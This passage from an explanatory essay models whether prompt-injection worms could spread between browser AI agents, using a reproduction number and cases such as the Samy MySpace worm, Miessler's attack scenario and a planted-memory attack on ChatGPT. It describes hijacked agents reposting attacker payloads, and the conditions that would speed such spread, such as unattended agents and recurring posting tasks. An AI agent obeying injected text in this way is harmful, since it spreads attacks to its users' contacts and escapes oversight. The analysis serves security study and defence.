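The worm also depended on one flaw in one site. Grossman gives this as one reason such worms are easier to stop than ordinary internet viruses, since closing the infected site quarantines them. A browser agent can carry a payload from X to WhatsApp or from an email to a forum, and no company controls all of these services. If the payload sits behind a link, taking down the linked page would have much the same effect as closing MySpace. If agents pass on copies of the payload itself, each site and each browser maker would have to act separately.

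Later worms didn't spread as far. Kamkar said in ABC News' *MySpace Hacker Tells His Story* that others had tried to reuse his code but new restrictions kept them from getting far. A similar worm on Twitter, which spread links to a site called StalkDaily, got into about 200 accounts. Internet News' *Twitter Still Under Siege by Worm* reported that Twitter was still fighting the worm's fourth variant days later. The platforms had gotten better at limiting such outbreaks but were still blocking them one version at a time, as Perplexity would later do with Comet.

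### When more people use agents and fewer watch them

The strongest reason to expect growth is that *a*, the share of readers using an agent that can post, will probably rise. In the third example, a message to 300 contacts has an R of 0.24 because only three of them read it through such an agent. If 30 did, R would be 2.4 with the same payload. R reaches 1 when a little over 4% of contacts read the message this way.

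In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (2026), the security writer Miessler makes a version of this argument. He imagines attackers who spend months collecting email addresses and web forms, then wait to attack until most people have connected an AI system to their messages. He expects this to become likely in late 2026 or early 2027. His scenario combines two dangers, a large initial attack and a worm that spreads from it. A long list of targets gives the attacker many hijacks on the first day whatever R is, but the attack spreads further only if the hijacked agents can pass the message on. Many systems that read email may summarize it without sending anything, and those add nothing to *a*.

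Letting agents work unattended would raise *w*, because it removes the confirmation request that has stopped several attacks. More capable agents would also raise it, because they are less likely to fail partway through a task. If a browser agent with posting access could read a planted memory like the one in LayerX's attack on ChatGPT, it might post the payload in session after session, which would take *w* above 1.

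Unattended agents would also shorten the time between hops. R measures how many hijacks each hijack leads to, not how quickly they happen. If the next agent arrives only when somebody asks for a summary, a hop could take a day. Even a chain with R = 4 would then need most of a week to pass a thousand hijacks, which would give browser makers time to block the payload. If agents checked the same pages every half hour, browser makers would have an afternoon to block it.

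There are good reasons to doubt that growth will follow. *h* may fall as *a* rises, and if it fell just as fast, the two changes would cancel out. A handful of companies also run most of the popular browser agents. OpenAI says it can look for attacks across all its users, so a payload becomes easier to find each time it spreads. But this concentration also helps attackers, because a payload that works on a popular product works on a large share of all agents until the company blocks it.

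Experiments on a small imitation of Moltbook weakly support the same conclusion. *Mind Viruses* tested whether a newly registered agent would take up an idea and repost it on a site where six other agents had been active. The agent often recognized the names of the same few agents, which may have made another post seem useless, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have limited the spread. They still believe that a self-spreading idea spreads much more easily on their small site than it would on Moltbook, where posts are far more varied. A browser agent on the open web encounters an even wider mix of text, most of it written for people.

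Attackers may not want a worm. Someone stealing login codes gains little from having every victim post a copy of the attack in public, where moderators and researchers will see it. The Samy worm became famous because its author wanted to be noticed, at least by his friends. Someone with the same motive who wrote a comment that hijacks agents could cause a lot of trouble even with R below 1, if the original comment reached a large enough audience.

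R is most likely to exceed 1 among agents with recurring tasks, such as posting on a forum every day. If many such agents followed one another's posts, *a* would approach 1 within that group. With the other factors at the higher rates, a post would then need only 13 new readers to keep a chain growing.
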